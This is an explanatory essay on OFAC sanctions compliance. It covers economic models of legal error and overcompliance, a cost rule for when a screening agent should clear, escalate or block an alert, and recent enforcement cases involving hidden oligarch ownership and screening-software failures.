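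In their model, a firm chooses how far to push a harmful activity. Let x be that level, H(x) the expected harm and F(x) the probability that a court will find the firm over the line, in which case it pays for all the harm. At the level that is best for society, pushing x slightly further changes the firm's expected profit at the rate

[1 − F(x)]·H′(x) − F′(x)·H(x),

where H′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the probability of liability rise with x. If the result is positive, firms go too far. If it is negative, they hold back too much. The first term reflects the chance of escaping liability, which weakens the incentive to comply. The second reflects the fact that a more cautious firm is less likely to have to pay anything at all, which strengthens the incentive.

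For sanctions, x could be how close a customer may be to a blocked person before the firm turns the customer away. Suppose a firm has a 40 percent chance of being held liable for $1 million of harm. Dropping its riskiest group of customers would reduce the expected harm by $10,000 and the chance of liability by one percentage point. The firm would save 40 percent of $10,000 plus 1 percent of $1 million, or $14,000, so it would give up as much as $14,000 of legitimate business to prevent $10,000 of harm. If dropping the group reduced the chance of liability by only 0.2 percentage points, the firm would save $6,000 and might keep customers it ought to drop.

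This model predicts overcompliance only if a firm slightly over the line pays for all the harm it causes. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998) contrasts this assumption with one made by the legal scholars Kahan and Grady, who hold that a careless person pays only for harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, the best height for a fence around a cricket ground is ten feet, but courts mistakenly require eleven. The owner of a ten-foot fence pays only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet. That costs less than raising the fence, so the owner leaves it at ten. On this view, legal error can lead people to take too little care but never too much.

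Sanctions liability looks closer to the cliff assumption. Once blocked persons own 50 percent of a supplier, the entire payment to the supplier is a violation, and the firm gets no deduction for harm that would have happened anyway. Under that assumption, Schwartz expects excessive care to dominate unless legal errors vary greatly. Calfee and Craswell add that risk aversion pushes firms further towards overcompliance.

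Neither prediction is certain to hold for sanctions. A low chance of detection encourages firms to comply less, and for some family trusts the range of possible legal answers may be wide enough for a firm to gamble. Schwartz also describes models in which people choose only whether to comply. In those models, both punishing the innocent and acquitting the guilty reduce compliance. He warns that the lack of evidence about how often legal errors occur, and how people respond to them, greatly limits the practical use of all this work.

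Higher penalties don't fix the problem. A traditional formula sets the penalty at the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so if OFAC caught one violation in ten, the penalty would be ten times the harm. Calfee and Craswell show that under a cliff the right multiplier is always smaller than the formula's, and sometimes less than one. *Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) later compared several penalty regimes and also found that the traditional formula does not generally produce the best deterrence.

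### Clear rules and vague standards

Regulators also choose how vague the law is. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. With a rule, they decide before people act, as OFAC did when it set a 50 percent threshold. With a standard, they decide afterwards, as when OFAC determines whether a blocked person kept an interest in a trust. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards usually cost more to apply, both for people deciding what to do and for whoever judges them later. People are more likely to follow a law when they can find out what it requires at little expense.

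OFAC writes a rule once, while firms must interpret a standard again for each customer it might cover, so the large number of screening decisions is a reason to prefer rules. However, owners can easily evade a fixed threshold by selling down to 49 percent. An AI agent can make it much cheaper to read trust deeds and old company filings, which lowers the cost of applying a standard, but better reading cannot reveal what OFAC has not yet decided.

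Firms may prefer a stricter rule to a vague one. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) summarises a paper by the legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov, who find that more uncertainty about law or facts harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to attract enforcement. They find that firms recover little of the loss by adjusting their level of caution. They use this to explain why large, well-advised companies accept less favourable rules in exchange for clarity. Davis Polk's defence of the ownership test against OFAC's 2026 advisory fits this pattern.

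### The expected cost of one alert

These models describe a firm's general policy, but an agent must also decide what to do with each alert. C. K. Chow published a rule for such decisions in 1970. It lets a classifier abstain on difficult cases, usually so that a person or a slower method can take over. Computer scientists call this the reject option, but in sanctions work it means escalating an alert, not rejecting a payment. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* lists later applications in its bibliography, such as scoring sleep stages and identifying people by their footsteps, where the stakes are lower than in freezing a bank account.

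*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes Chow's approach as minimising expected loss, counting both wrong answers and abstentions. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, the classifier should answer "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 1 − c, answer "no" when it is below c, and abstain in between. With c at 0.2, it answers only when one class is more than 80 percent likely. The decision is the same at 88 percent as at 96 percent, so the classifier doesn't need to estimate the probability that precisely.

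Chow's version treats both kinds of error as equally costly, which they are not in sanctions screening. Let p be the probability that the party is blocked, L the loss from a miss, E the cost of a review, B the cost of a wrongful block and r the reviewer's miss rate, meaning the share of blocked parties that the reviewer mistakenly clears. If the reviewer never blocks an innocent party, the expected costs are:

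- **Clear:** pL
- **Escalate:** E + rpL
- **Block:** (1 − p)B

This illustrative example sets L at $200,000, E at $30, r at 0.1 and B at $500, though actual penalties vary enormously. Clearing costs the same as escalating when pL = E + rpL, which gives p = E / [(1 − r)L], or 1 in 6,000. Escalating costs the same as blocking when p = (B − E) / (rL + B), or about 2.3 percent. The agent should clear when p is below 1 in 6,000, block when p is above about 2.3 percent and escalate in between.

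In the invented bank, 19 of the 2,019 alerts are genuine, so the probability p that an average alert is genuine is about 0.94 percent. Clearing that alert would cost $1,882 on average, blocking it $495 and escalating it $218, so the agent should escalate it.

Rejecting the payment is never the cheapest option when the only question is whether the party is blocked. If OFAC penalised returning a blocked person's money as heavily as sending it on, rejecting would cost pL plus whatever the refusal cost an innocent customer, which is always more than the pL cost of clearing.

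Asking for documents can be cheaper than every other option. At a p of 5 percent, blocking costs $475 and escalating costs $1,030. Suppose that asking for a birth certificate costs $50 in staff time and delay, and that innocent customers always supply one. Asking is then the cheapest choice if fewer than about 4 percent of blocked parties could pass the check with false papers.

### Why over-refusal can be the cheaper choice

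The result depends heavily on whose losses B includes. B may be a few hundred dollars or less if the firm counts only its own lost profit and the cost of handling complaints, but thousands of dollars if it also counts the customer's missed rent or lost contract. The table changes only B.

| Cost of a wrongful block (B) | Clear when p is below | Block when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
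| $200 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.84% |
| $500 | 1 in 6,000 | 2.3% |
| $5,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 20% |
| $50,000 | 1 in 6,000 | 71% |

If blocking an innocent customer costs the firm $20, it never escalates, because having someone read the file costs more. At $200, it blocks the average alert in the invented bank. If nothing distinguishes the 2,019 alerts from one another, blocking them all costs the firm $400,000 in lost business. Reviewing them all costs about $440,000, most of it from the two or so sanctioned customers that reviewers would be expected to miss. The firm saves about $40,000 by blocking everyone, but if each innocent customer loses $4,800, together they lose $9.6 million.

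A fee of $21 from each flagged customer would make review the cheaper choice for the firm, and an innocent customer would pay it to avoid losing $4,800. Hamdani expects transaction costs to prevent this bargain. A customer may not know why a payment has stopped, and a bank that offered to sell reviews to suspected sanctions targets would have to justify doing so.

Heavier penalties make a firm more willing to risk a wrongful block. Doubling L to $400,000, with B at $500, lowers the blocking threshold from 2.3 to about 1.2 percent. Hamdani's first remedy, reducing L, makes the firm block less, but it also makes the firm clear more without review. Suppose a wrongful block costs $5,000 in total, of which the firm bears a tenth, and the government also cuts L to a tenth of the original $200,000. The firm then blocks above about 19 percent, close to the 20 percent that would be right if it counted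 everyone's losses. But it also clears without review up to a p of 1 in 600, ten times the earlier risk. Hamdani limits the remedy to firms that lose something with each lawful item they remove. If B is zero, the firm will keep blocking unless L is abolished.

Making review more accurate is a more promising way to reduce over-refusal. With B at $500, cutting the cost of a review from $30 to $3 raises the blocking threshold only from 2.3 to 2.4 percent. Cutting the reviewer's miss rate from 10 to 1 percent raises it to about 19 percent, almost as much as making the firm count the customer's loss would. This supports Spier and Van Loo (2025), who dispute that liability for online platforms must discourage lawful activity. They argue that earlier economic reasoning neglected both the money platforms make from bad actors and the feasibility of automated monitoring. A bank with accurate tools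 can profitably keep more innocent customers, but it still has little reason to keep those who are difficult to tell apart from blocked persons.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The rule works only if p is accurate, and the agent's stated confidence may not be. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which are "impossible in practice". If an agent puts p at 1 in 10,000 for a group of alerts in which 1 in 500 parties is actually blocked, it will clear them at an average cost of $400 each, when escalating would have cost $70 each.

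Checking such small probabilities takes a lot of data. Even if a bank thoroughly investigated 18,000 cleared customers and found none blocked, it could be only 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 6,000. Banks rarely learn whether the customers they clear were actually blocked, so an agent's everyday results will not reveal the problem.

A bank could instead choose the two thresholds from past results rather than stated probabilities. *Abstaining Classification* describes methods that do this using a curve of correct detections against false alarms, and reports that they outperform Chow's rule on real data. One version also caps the share of cases the classifier may leave undecided. A bank with a small review team needs such a cap, because the simple rule assumes that it can buy any number of reviews at $30 each.

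More reviews can also make each one less accurate. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 alerts containing 10 blocked persons and misses one of them. The agent then finds another 4,000 alerts containing one blocked person. Their p of 1 in 4,000 is above the clearing threshold, so under the rule the agent escalates them all. If the extra work tires the reviewers and raises their miss rate from 10 to 30 percent, they will miss about 3.3 of the 11 blocked persons. If the agent had cleared the extra alerts instead, the reviewers and the agent would have missed one each, or two in total.

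The reviewer's miss rate also differs between cases. Later research on "learning to defer" therefore compares the agent's likely error on a case with the reviewer's. Two alerts may both have a p of 1 percent. If a birth certificate would settle the first, the reviewer might miss only 2 percent of blocked parties in such cases, and escalating would cost $70. If the second involves a secretive trust and the reviewer would miss 60 percent, escalating would cost $1,230 and blocking would cost $495. An agent that considered only its own uncertainty would escalate both, even though blocking is less expensive in the second case. The reviewer may also repeat the agent's errors, especially after reading the agent's summary before the evidence.

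Shared errors matter even more when one agent handles millions of cases. Suppose it clears a million alerts and misses 100 blocked persons on average. If the errors are independent, it will usually miss between 80 and 120. But the average is also 100 if there is a 1 percent chance that the agent misreads a common way of spelling Arabic names and misses 10,000, and a 99 percent chance that it misses none. The expected cost is $20 million either way, but in the bad case the firm loses $2 billion. A blocked person who discovered the flaw could also use it repeatedly, which would raise the average. Human reviewers are less likely to all make the same mistake.

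### Uncertain facts and uncertain law

The probability p can reflect two kinds of doubt. An agent may be unsure of the facts, or it may know them but be unsure how OFAC would apply the law to them. Let q be the probability that the suspected facts are true, and s the probability that OFAC would find a blocked interest if they were. If no other facts could make the party blocked, p = qs.

In the Cypriot case, the only doubt is about the shareholder's identity, so s is close to 1 and q might be 5 percent. In another case, a founder gave his company to a nephew before being listed and still advises him. If the documents establish all this, q is close to 1, but s might be 5 percent. In both cases p is about 5 percent, so the cost rule gives the same result for both. Yet a date of birth could settle the first case, while further research into the second might only confirm what the agent already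 knows.

The usual escalation path suits the first kind of doubt. A level-2 investigator can obtain a birth certificate, but has no special knowledge of how OFAC will interpret "interest" in a family arrangement. When the doubt is about interpretation, r may be very high, and sending the case to an alert reviewer wastes money without reducing the risk much. These cases should go to a lawyer, or to whoever can apply to OFAC for a licence.

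Legal doubt also links the outcomes of different cases. If a bank has 500 unrelated name matches, each with a 5 percent chance of being blocked, about 25 of the customers will be blocked. But if it has 500 family trusts with the same structure and unresolved legal question, there is a 95 percent chance that none is blocked and a 5 percent chance that all are. Reviewing the trusts one at a time would mean answering the same question 500 times, perhaps inconsistently. One $20,000 legal opinion would cover them all, at $40 each. An agent that recognises a recurring legal question should therefore escalate it once and hold the cases that depend on it.

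## Enforcement cases about hidden ownership

The rule for deciding alerts depends on L, the loss from a miss. Much of that loss may be the penalty, which OFAC calculates from published guidelines. In 2025, OFAC brought several cases over property that Russian oligarchs held through trusts, relatives and shell companies. The penalties ranged from about $9,000 to more than $50 million per dealing, depending largely on the sums involved and what people at the firm knew.

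### How OFAC sets a penalty

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty for each violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater (copy of one programme's regulations at CustomsMobile). Treasury set the $377,700 figure in a notice effective 15 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The figure usually rises with inflation each year, but the 2025 maximum still applies because a government shutdown left no price index for October 2025 from which to calculate the increase (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*).

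OFAC sets the base penalty according to whether the case is egregious and whether the violator reported it voluntarily. The table shows the four possible base penalties if the Cypriot trading company turns out to be blocked after the importer's $48,000 has gone through.

| | Not self-disclosed | Voluntarily self-disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious | Amount from a schedule: $50,000 | Half the transaction value: $24,000 |
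| Egregious | Statutory maximum: $377,700 | Half the maximum: $188,850 |

The schedule rounds each transaction up to the top of a band, so self-disclosure can cut the base penalty by more than half. In an example from Mr. Sanctions, the base penalty for a $5,000 transaction falls from $10,000 to $2,500. The highest band carries the fixed maximum of $377,700, and in a non-egregious case that the firm discloses, the base penalty cannot exceed $188,850 per violation.

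OFAC's enforcement guidelines list the general factors it uses to decide whether a case is egregious and how far the final penalty should depart from the base penalty. Four factors weigh most in deciding whether a case is egregious: whether the violator acted wilfully or recklessly, whether managers were aware of the conduct, how much it harmed the aims of the sanctions, and how large and sophisticated the violator is. OFAC then considers other factors, including the compliance programme, later improvements and cooperation. Substantial cooperation without self-disclosure generally reduces the base penalty by 25 to 40 percent, and a first violation can reduce it by up to 25 percent.

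In February, OFAC (2026) announced a settlement with an American who had managed four Syrian real estate companies while sanctions on Syria were in force. OFAC classed the conduct as egregious, and the American had not disclosed it. The American agreed to pay $3,777,000 for 20 apparent violations. The fixed maximum was $377,700 per violation, or $7,554,000 in total, so the settlement was exactly half the maximum.

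Disclosure earns credit only if it comes early enough. A report generally doesn't count as voluntary if the government already knew of the violation, or if a bank had to report a similar one because it blocked a payment. An agent that discovers it has already paid a blocked company should therefore escalate the discovery at once. If the importer waits and its bank blocks the next payment to the same supplier, the importer could lose the credit because of the bank's report. The potential penalty can be very large when software repeats an error. JD Supra's *OFAC Enforcement Spotlight* reports that the broker Interactive Brokers disclosed its violations and settled for about $11.8 million, in a case where the maximum penalty could have exceeded $5 billion.

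### GVA Capital

GVA Capital, a venture capital firm in San Francisco, received a penalty of $215,988,868 in June 2025. One of its founders knew Suleiman Kerimov, a Russian oligarch. In 2016, before the United States sanctioned Kerimov, GVA's senior managers visited his estate in France at least twice to offer him an investment in an American company, according to OFAC (2025). They showed him prototypes, and he agreed to invest.

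After that, GVA dealt with Kerimov's nephew, Nariman Gadzhiev, who passed on requests from "the Investor". The two sides agreed on a $20 million investment. The money came from Prosperity Investments, a Guernsey partnership, and went to GVA Auto, a Delaware company that GVA had created to hold the investment.

OFAC listed Kerimov on 6 April 2018. GVA asked for a legal opinion and received it on 15 May. The opinion concluded that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned 50 percent or more of it. OFAC calls this conclusion incorrect. It found that Kerimov had an interest in Prosperity through Heritage Trust, a Delaware trust formed in 2017 to hold his American assets. The opinion also contained a warning that no sale or transfer of the shares could involve Kerimov, directly or indirectly. GVA then made or attempted four dealings.

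| Date | Dealing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Prosperity transfers its interest to Definition Services, another company under Heritage Trust | $18.5 million |
| June 2019 | GVA tries to sell the interest | $20 million |
| August 2020 | GVA tries to sell the interest and two other investments | $50 million |
| April–May 2021 | GVA tries to distribute the American company's shares | $18.5 million |
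| **Total** | | **$107 million** |

The statutory maximum for the four violations was $214 million, twice the $107 million at which OFAC valued them. Only the first dealing went through, and it left the ultimate ownership unchanged. OFAC counted the three failed attempts at the full value GVA had intended. The remaining $1,988,868 of the penalty was for GVA's response to a subpoena. The firm produced about 173 documents, certified that its answer was complete, and about two years later handed over about 1,300 more. OFAC acknowledged that GVA had no recent record of violations but did not reduce the penalty.

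OFAC found that GVA's senior managers had "actual knowledge" that the money came from Kerimov and that he kept an interest in the investment. They had met him, they understood that his nephew spoke for him, and their own lawyers had warned them. The mistaken opinion gave them little protection because it also described the conduct they had to avoid. The case therefore does not show what happens to a firm that innocently misreads the 50 Percent Rule.

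An agent that only compared names would have cleared all four dealings. Neither Prosperity nor Definition carried Kerimov's name, and OFAC did not list Gadzhiev until November 2022, more than a year after the last attempt. Calculating ownership would not have flagged the dealings either, because the calculation would have ended at a trust with no listed owner on paper.

GVA's correspondence contained evidence of the hidden ownership. During the attempted sale in 2019, the firm formally negotiated with the trust's American fiduciary, whose approval it needed. But before making the official proposal, it sent the terms to Gadzhiev, a listed man's nephew who had no right to approve the sale, and asked him to help obtain a decision. An agent drafting those messages should have stopped when Gadzhiev received the terms before the fiduciary did. GVA already had a duty to freeze and report the investment,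 so abandoning the sale would not have been enough. The agent should have escalated the case to the sanctions lawyers and attached the messages, because the lawyers had based their opinion on nominal ownership.

### IPI Partners

Kerimov's money also went into American data centres. IPI Partners, a private equity firm in Chicago, agreed in December 2025 to pay $11,485,352 over Definition Services' investments in an IPI fund. OFAC (2025) found the case non-egregious. It described what IPI had reason to know, which is a lower standard than the actual knowledge it found at GVA.

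In August 2017, a former banker introduced a senior member of IPI's investment committee to Gadzhiev, describing Gadzhiev as Kerimov's nephew and representative. Definition committed $25 million to the fund the following month. In November, the senior member spent an afternoon with Kerimov at his estate in Nice. Definition committed another $25 million on 29 March 2018, eight days before OFAC listed Kerimov.

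IPI then did much of what a compliance manual would recommend:

- It asked experienced sanctions lawyers whether it had to block Definition's account. They concluded that it did not, because Kerimov did not formally own 50 percent of Definition.
- It screened the other people and entities in the documents with a well-known commercial product, which found no matches.
- It obtained written confirmation that Kerimov was not affiliated with Definition or its owners.
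- It obtained a further statement that none of the money came, directly or indirectly, from a sanctioned person.

But IPI had not told the lawyers about the meetings with Kerimov and Gadzhiev, or that someone had told its senior member the banker was Kerimov's "gatekeeper". It kept dealing with Gadzhiev. Between July 2018 and June 2022, it made 18 capital calls on Definition, paid it 20 distributions and collected 13 management fees. OFAC counted these as 51 apparent violations.

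The base penalty under the schedule was $14,356,690, and OFAC reduced it by 20 percent. IPI had a clean record, but it received only limited credit for cooperation because it had been slow to provide it. It eventually waived legal privilege, which let OFAC compare the lawyers' advice with the facts the lawyers had received. If IPI had voluntarily disclosed the same 51 violations, the base penalty could not have exceeded about $9.6 million.

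An alert-review agent that saw only the screening results would have cleared Definition. An agent that read the trust papers would have seen that they identified Kerimov as the initial source of Heritage's funds. OFAC's March 2026 advisory treats a documented earlier interest of this kind as a reason to look further. The papers also conflicted with Definition's statement that none of its money came from a sanctioned person. A language model could have noticed the conflict by comparing the two documents, without knowing about the meetings in France, and should then have escalated the case instead of accepting the statement.

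The meetings would have been harder to find. The senior member knew about them, and calendars, travel bookings and emails that a compliance agent would not normally see may have contained traces of them. The agent needed to ask its own firm whether anyone had met Kerimov or dealt with people acting for him, because another certificate from Definition would not have provided this information. OFAC similarly says that lawyers' advice has to rest on all the material information in the organisation.

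### The fiduciary of a family trust

A week after the IPI settlement, OFAC (2025) announced another with an unnamed American lawyer and former government official, who agreed to pay $1,092,000. The lawyer had served as fiduciary of an oligarch's family trust, with power to invest its assets and make payments to its beneficiaries. The oligarch had supplied almost all the trust's money, though its formal grantor was a relative whose only income came from him. Another relative had no formal authority but often spoke to investors and fiduciaries on the oligarch's behalf.

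When OFAC listed the oligarch in April 2018, the lawyer consulted several law firms and hired sanctions specialists to investigate. They concluded that the trust did not appear to be blocked. OFAC has reason to believe their opinion rested partly on the understanding that the second relative had no substantive role in running the trust. In fact, he had such a role and continued in it. The lawyer stayed until mid-2022, authorising transfers, payments and agreements that OFAC counted as 122 apparent violations.

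This is the closest of the three cases to an honest mistake. The lawyer asked for advice, received consistent answers and acted on them. But OFAC found that someone who knew the oligarch's circle as personally as the lawyer did should have recognised that the relative's involvement let the oligarch keep control of decisions. It classed the case as non-egregious and set the base penalty at $6,245,136. The settlement is about 83 percent lower, which is more than the usual reductions for cooperation and a first violation combined. OFAC mentions both factors but does not explain the rest of the reduction.

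An agent managing the trust's payments would have started with the reassuring facts that neither relative had an ownership stake that would trigger the 50 Percent Rule and that a specialist firm had cleared the trust. If the agent had asked where the grantor's wealth came from, it would have traced it back to the oligarch. That link would have justified the investigation the lawyer commissioned, but it would not have settled whether the oligarch still had an interest.

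The legal opinion depended partly on one relative having no role in the trust, an assumption that could be checked against the trust's daily business. An agent could record that assumption with the clearance and reopen the case whenever the relative took part in a decision.

Civil liability is strict, so what IPI and the lawyer had reason to know affected only the amount they paid. In both releases, OFAC treats it as an aggravating factor. A firm that gave its lawyers every fact and still received wrong advice could also be liable, but neither case shows how much OFAC would penalize it.

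Sidley's *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* says that after checking who owns an entity, a firm must ask what contact the listed person has with the transaction and what interest they have in the property, "however remote or tangential". The cases support a narrower lesson for agents. In all three, a listed man had supplied the money, and a relative who spoke for him stayed involved after the listing. An agent that escalated whenever it found both facts would have caught all three cases without stopping every family trust.

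### Direct warnings and deliberate concealment

In other 2025 cases, ownership was easier to work out. Gracetown, a New York property manager, received 24 payments on behalf of a British Virgin Islands company that ultimately belonged to the oligarch Oleg Deripaska. Arnold & Porter's *OFAC Imposes $7.1 Million Penalty on Gracetown, Inc. for Sanctions Violations* (2025) reports that OFAC had expressly warned the firm in April 2018 about dealing with Deripaska or his property. The payments totaled $31,250, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). Gracetown also failed to report blocked assets for more than 45 months. Its penalty was $7,139,305, about 228 times the value of the payments.

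On the non-egregious schedule, the base penalty for these payments could have been at most $240,000, so the size of the actual penalty suggests that OFAC treated Gracetown's case as egregious. The payments averaged about $1,300, so an agent that checked ownership only for large transfers would have let them through. That agent would have stopped them if someone had entered OFAC's warning in the customer file and linked the offshore company to Deripaska.

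Two further cases involved deliberate concealment or wilful dealing. The estate agency Family International Realty and its owner hid two listed oligarchs' interest in luxury flats while renting out and selling the properties. OFAC counted 73 apparent violations and classed them as egregious. In November 2025, OFAC announced a penalty of $4,677,552 against an individual who had mortgaged, renovated and sold a blocked person's house. An AI agent working for either party would probably have received false or incomplete information from its user, so it would have had to check earlier title records to catch the scheme.

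The buyer of the house did not know it was blocked property. If the buyer was American, strict liability could apply to the purchase too, but OFAC mentions no penalty against anyone except the seller.

Several settlements from 2026 concern other kinds of violation. In the largest, Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed to pay $275 million, more than the total for all of 2025. It had bought gas from a Dubai trader who described it as Omani and Iraqi. According to OFAC (2026), red flags should have put Adani on notice that the gas came from Iran. The case concerned the cargo's origin rather than the seller's ownership, but the standard resembles the one in the IPI case. A firm can pay a very large sum for failing to draw a conclusion from evidence it already had. In September, an individual agreed to pay $1,427,230 for, among other things, advising an Iranian software company (OFAC,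 *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast*, 2026).

### Limits from the courts

Most firms settle, so courts seldom test how OFAC reads its own rules. ExxonMobil is an exception. In May 2014, it signed eight documents with the Russian oil company Rosneft, which was not blocked. Igor Sechin, whom OFAC had personally listed a few weeks earlier, signed them as Rosneft's president. In 2017, OFAC fined ExxonMobil $2 million, saying it had received a service from Sechin.

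ExxonMobil argued that American officials had described the sanctions as aimed at Sechin's personal assets, not his work for Rosneft. In *Exxon Mobil v. Mnuchin* (2019), a federal district court in Texas threw out the penalty. The court held that neither the regulations nor OFAC's public statements had given the company fair notice that the signatures were prohibited. OFAC had cited its published answer about sanctions on Burma, but the court did not consider that enough to warn a company dealing with Russia.

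An agent would have had the decisive fact in that case, because a search for the names on the documents would have matched Sechin exactly. It could not have known how OFAC would apply the law to a blocked man signing for a company that was not blocked, so the right response would have been to escalate to a lawyer. OFAC has since answered that question in its published guidance, so a firm that made the same mistake today could hardly claim surprise.

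A firm can argue lack of fair notice when the law is unclear, but not when it misjudged the facts. If the Cypriot shareholder turns out to be the listed man, the importer cannot argue that the 50 Percent Rule was vague. The argument is more promising for a new question about what counts as an interest in a trust, though OFAC can now cite the GVA, IPI and fiduciary releases as warnings. The ExxonMobil decision also comes from a single trial court, and other courts need not follow it.

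*Epsilon Electronics v. Treasury* (2017) concerned exports, but it shows how much evidence OFAC needs to prove that a firm had reason to know a fact. Epsilon, a Californian seller of car audio equipment, made 39 shipments to a distributor in Dubai. OFAC fined Epsilon about $4.1 million, arguing that the company had reason to know the goods were meant for Iran. The federal appeals court in Washington held that OFAC did not have to prove that any of the goods arrived in Iran. It upheld the finding of liability for 34 shipments, relying on evidence that the distributor sold its goods in Iran and that Epsilon could have found this out.

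The court set aside the finding on the last five shipments because OFAC had not adequately explained why it discounted emails suggesting that the distributor wanted those goods for a shop in Dubai. The court sent the case back to OFAC, and Epsilon settled in 2018 for $1.5 million.

An agent checking Epsilon's orders should have paused when it found the distributor's public links to Iran and asked where the goods were going. For the later orders, it should have kept the emails about the Dubai shop and recorded its reasons for believing them. OFAC may reject such evidence, but under *Epsilon* the agency has to explain why. An agent that records only a risk score would leave its firm with much less evidence to present in court.

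### What the public record leaves out

OFAC announced 14 enforcement actions in 2025. Sidley counts 11 settlements and three penalty notices, totaling more than $265 million. GVA accounts for about 81 percent of that total, and the other 13 actions averaged less than $4 million each. The 2024 total was $48.8 million from 12 actions, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*. The 2023 total was $1.5 billion. Because a few cases determine each year's total, it is a poor measure of the risk to an ordinary firm. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) counted five actions in 2026 by the time it went to press.

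Six of the 2025 actions concerned oligarchs' property. OFAC classed the cases against GVA, Family International Realty and the seller of the house as egregious, and the size of Gracetown's penalty suggests that its case was too. OFAC classed the cases against IPI and the trust fiduciary as non-egregious. Deliberate or knowing conduct is therefore common among the published cases. That might be because hidden-ownership violations are usually deliberate, or because OFAC rarely imposes public penalties for those that aren't.

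The published record isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. OFAC can close a case with no action or with a cautionary letter, and it does not routinely publish either. It publishes penalties and settlements but, as Mr. Sanctions notes, does not name the individuals involved. Undetected violations don't appear in the record at all. OFAC also writes the releases itself, and when a case settles, no court tests its account of what the firm should have known.

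We can't tell from published penalties how often OFAC punishes blameless errors about ownership, because cases it closes quietly don't appear in the record. Suppose the record contained five such penalties. OFAC would have punished one in 200 of these errors if it had examined 1,000, but half if it had examined only ten.

This makes it hard to choose a value for L in the cost rule. IPI paid about $225,000 for each of its 51 dealings, close to the $200,000 in the earlier example. The trust fiduciary paid about $9,000 for each of 122 violations, and GVA about $53.5 million for each of four. These figures cover only violations that OFAC found and chose to punish. If a blameless miss had a one-in-two chance of a penalty like IPI's, L would be about $113,000, and the agent should escalate any alert with a probability above roughly 1 in 3,400. If the chance were one in 200, L would be about $1,100,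 and the firm would save money by clearing every alert below 3 percent, including the average alert in the invented bank. The second calculation leaves out legal fees, lost reputation and the harm that sanctions are meant to prevent, but the right threshold still depends heavily on the chance that a blameless miss is penalized, which OFAC does not publish.

The same gap affects anyone who uses the releases to train or test an agent. The releases describe trusts and family arrangements in which OFAC found a blocked person's interest, after investigations with subpoenas and years of hindsight, but they include no comparable set of trusts that OFAC examined and found to be genuine. An agent that flagged every oligarch's relative would score perfectly on these cases, and the test would not measure how many innocent families it had stopped.

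## Enforcement cases about screening software and alert handling

In most of the oligarch cases, people at the firm knew the hidden owner or dealt with a relative who spoke for him. OFAC also penalises firms where apparently nobody realised that a customer was blocked, because the screening software missed the name or someone mishandled the alert. These latter cases are the best available evidence of how strict liability applies to unintentional machine errors.

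### Names the software did not match

On 24 February 2015, Apple screened its app developers against OFAC's new listings and found no matches. The listings included SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian company that sold apps in Apple's App Store. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple had recorded the name as "SIS DOO", and its screening tool did not match the two spellings. The suffix "d.o.o." only indicates limited liability, like "Ltd". Apple also had the company's address, which matched the one OFAC had published. It did not find the match until February 2017, after improving the tool.

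OFAC (2020) found that Amazon's screening software let through orders addressed to "Yalta, Krimea", although Yalta is a city in Crimea, a region under American sanctions. In several hundred cases, the software also failed to flag correctly spelled names and addresses of listed persons.

A subsidiary of Cobham Holdings, an American aviation and electronics company, sold electronic switches to a Russian company called Almaz Antey Telecommunications. On 16 July 2014, OFAC listed the Russian company's parent, JSC Almaz-Antey. Two weeks later, the subsidiary screened its customer again, got no alert and shipped goods worth $745,322. Cobham had set its third-party software to "fuzzy" to find partial matches, but the software returned only entries containing every word in the search, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27, 2018* (2018). Cobham had searched for "Almaz Antey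 Telecom", and the parent's entry did not contain "telecom".

A language model can easily tell that "SIS DOO" and "SIS d.o.o." are the same name, and that "Krimea" is Crimea. But an agent that only reviews alerts would never have seen these cases, because the software raised no alert. To catch them, an agent would have to run the searches itself. Cobham's tool would still have returned nothing for the customer's full name, but an agent that did not take this as proof that the customer was clear could have searched for "Almaz Antey" alone and found the parent.

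Better matching does not help if the relevant data is not screened. OFAC attributes Amazon's errors mainly to screening that did not fully analyse the relevant customer and transaction data, which may be why even correctly spelled names got through.

### Out-of-date lists and unchecked records

In October 2026, Bank of America agreed to pay OFAC $11,662,930 for 475 apparent violations worth about $14.8 million. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026) describes several failures, two of which involved out-of-date lists. For five weeks in 2023, a mistake by someone at an outside vendor left OFAC's latest changes out of the bank's screening file, and the bank processed six transactions worth $100,828 for listed entities. It found the error about a month after another American bank had blocked one of the payments. In February 2025, a fault in the bank's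 own systems kept the previous day's listings out of the file, and the bank processed 26 transactions for a listed ship management company in a single day.

Other firms had a current list but did not check everyone against it. SkyGeek, an aviation supplier, screened customers only when they signed up. In early 2024, it made four shipments and attempted two refunds to two companies in the United Arab Emirates that OFAC had listed after they signed up. Morrison Foerster reports a penalty of $22,172. Apple had the full name of SIS's majority owner, whom OFAC had also listed, but did not screen him because its records described him as an "account administrator" and not as a developer.

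An AI agent would not remove errors of this kind. A model cannot recognise a listing made yesterday unless someone gives it the updated list, and if it relied on its training data it could be years out of date. An ordinary program can check whether the file contains OFAC's latest additions.

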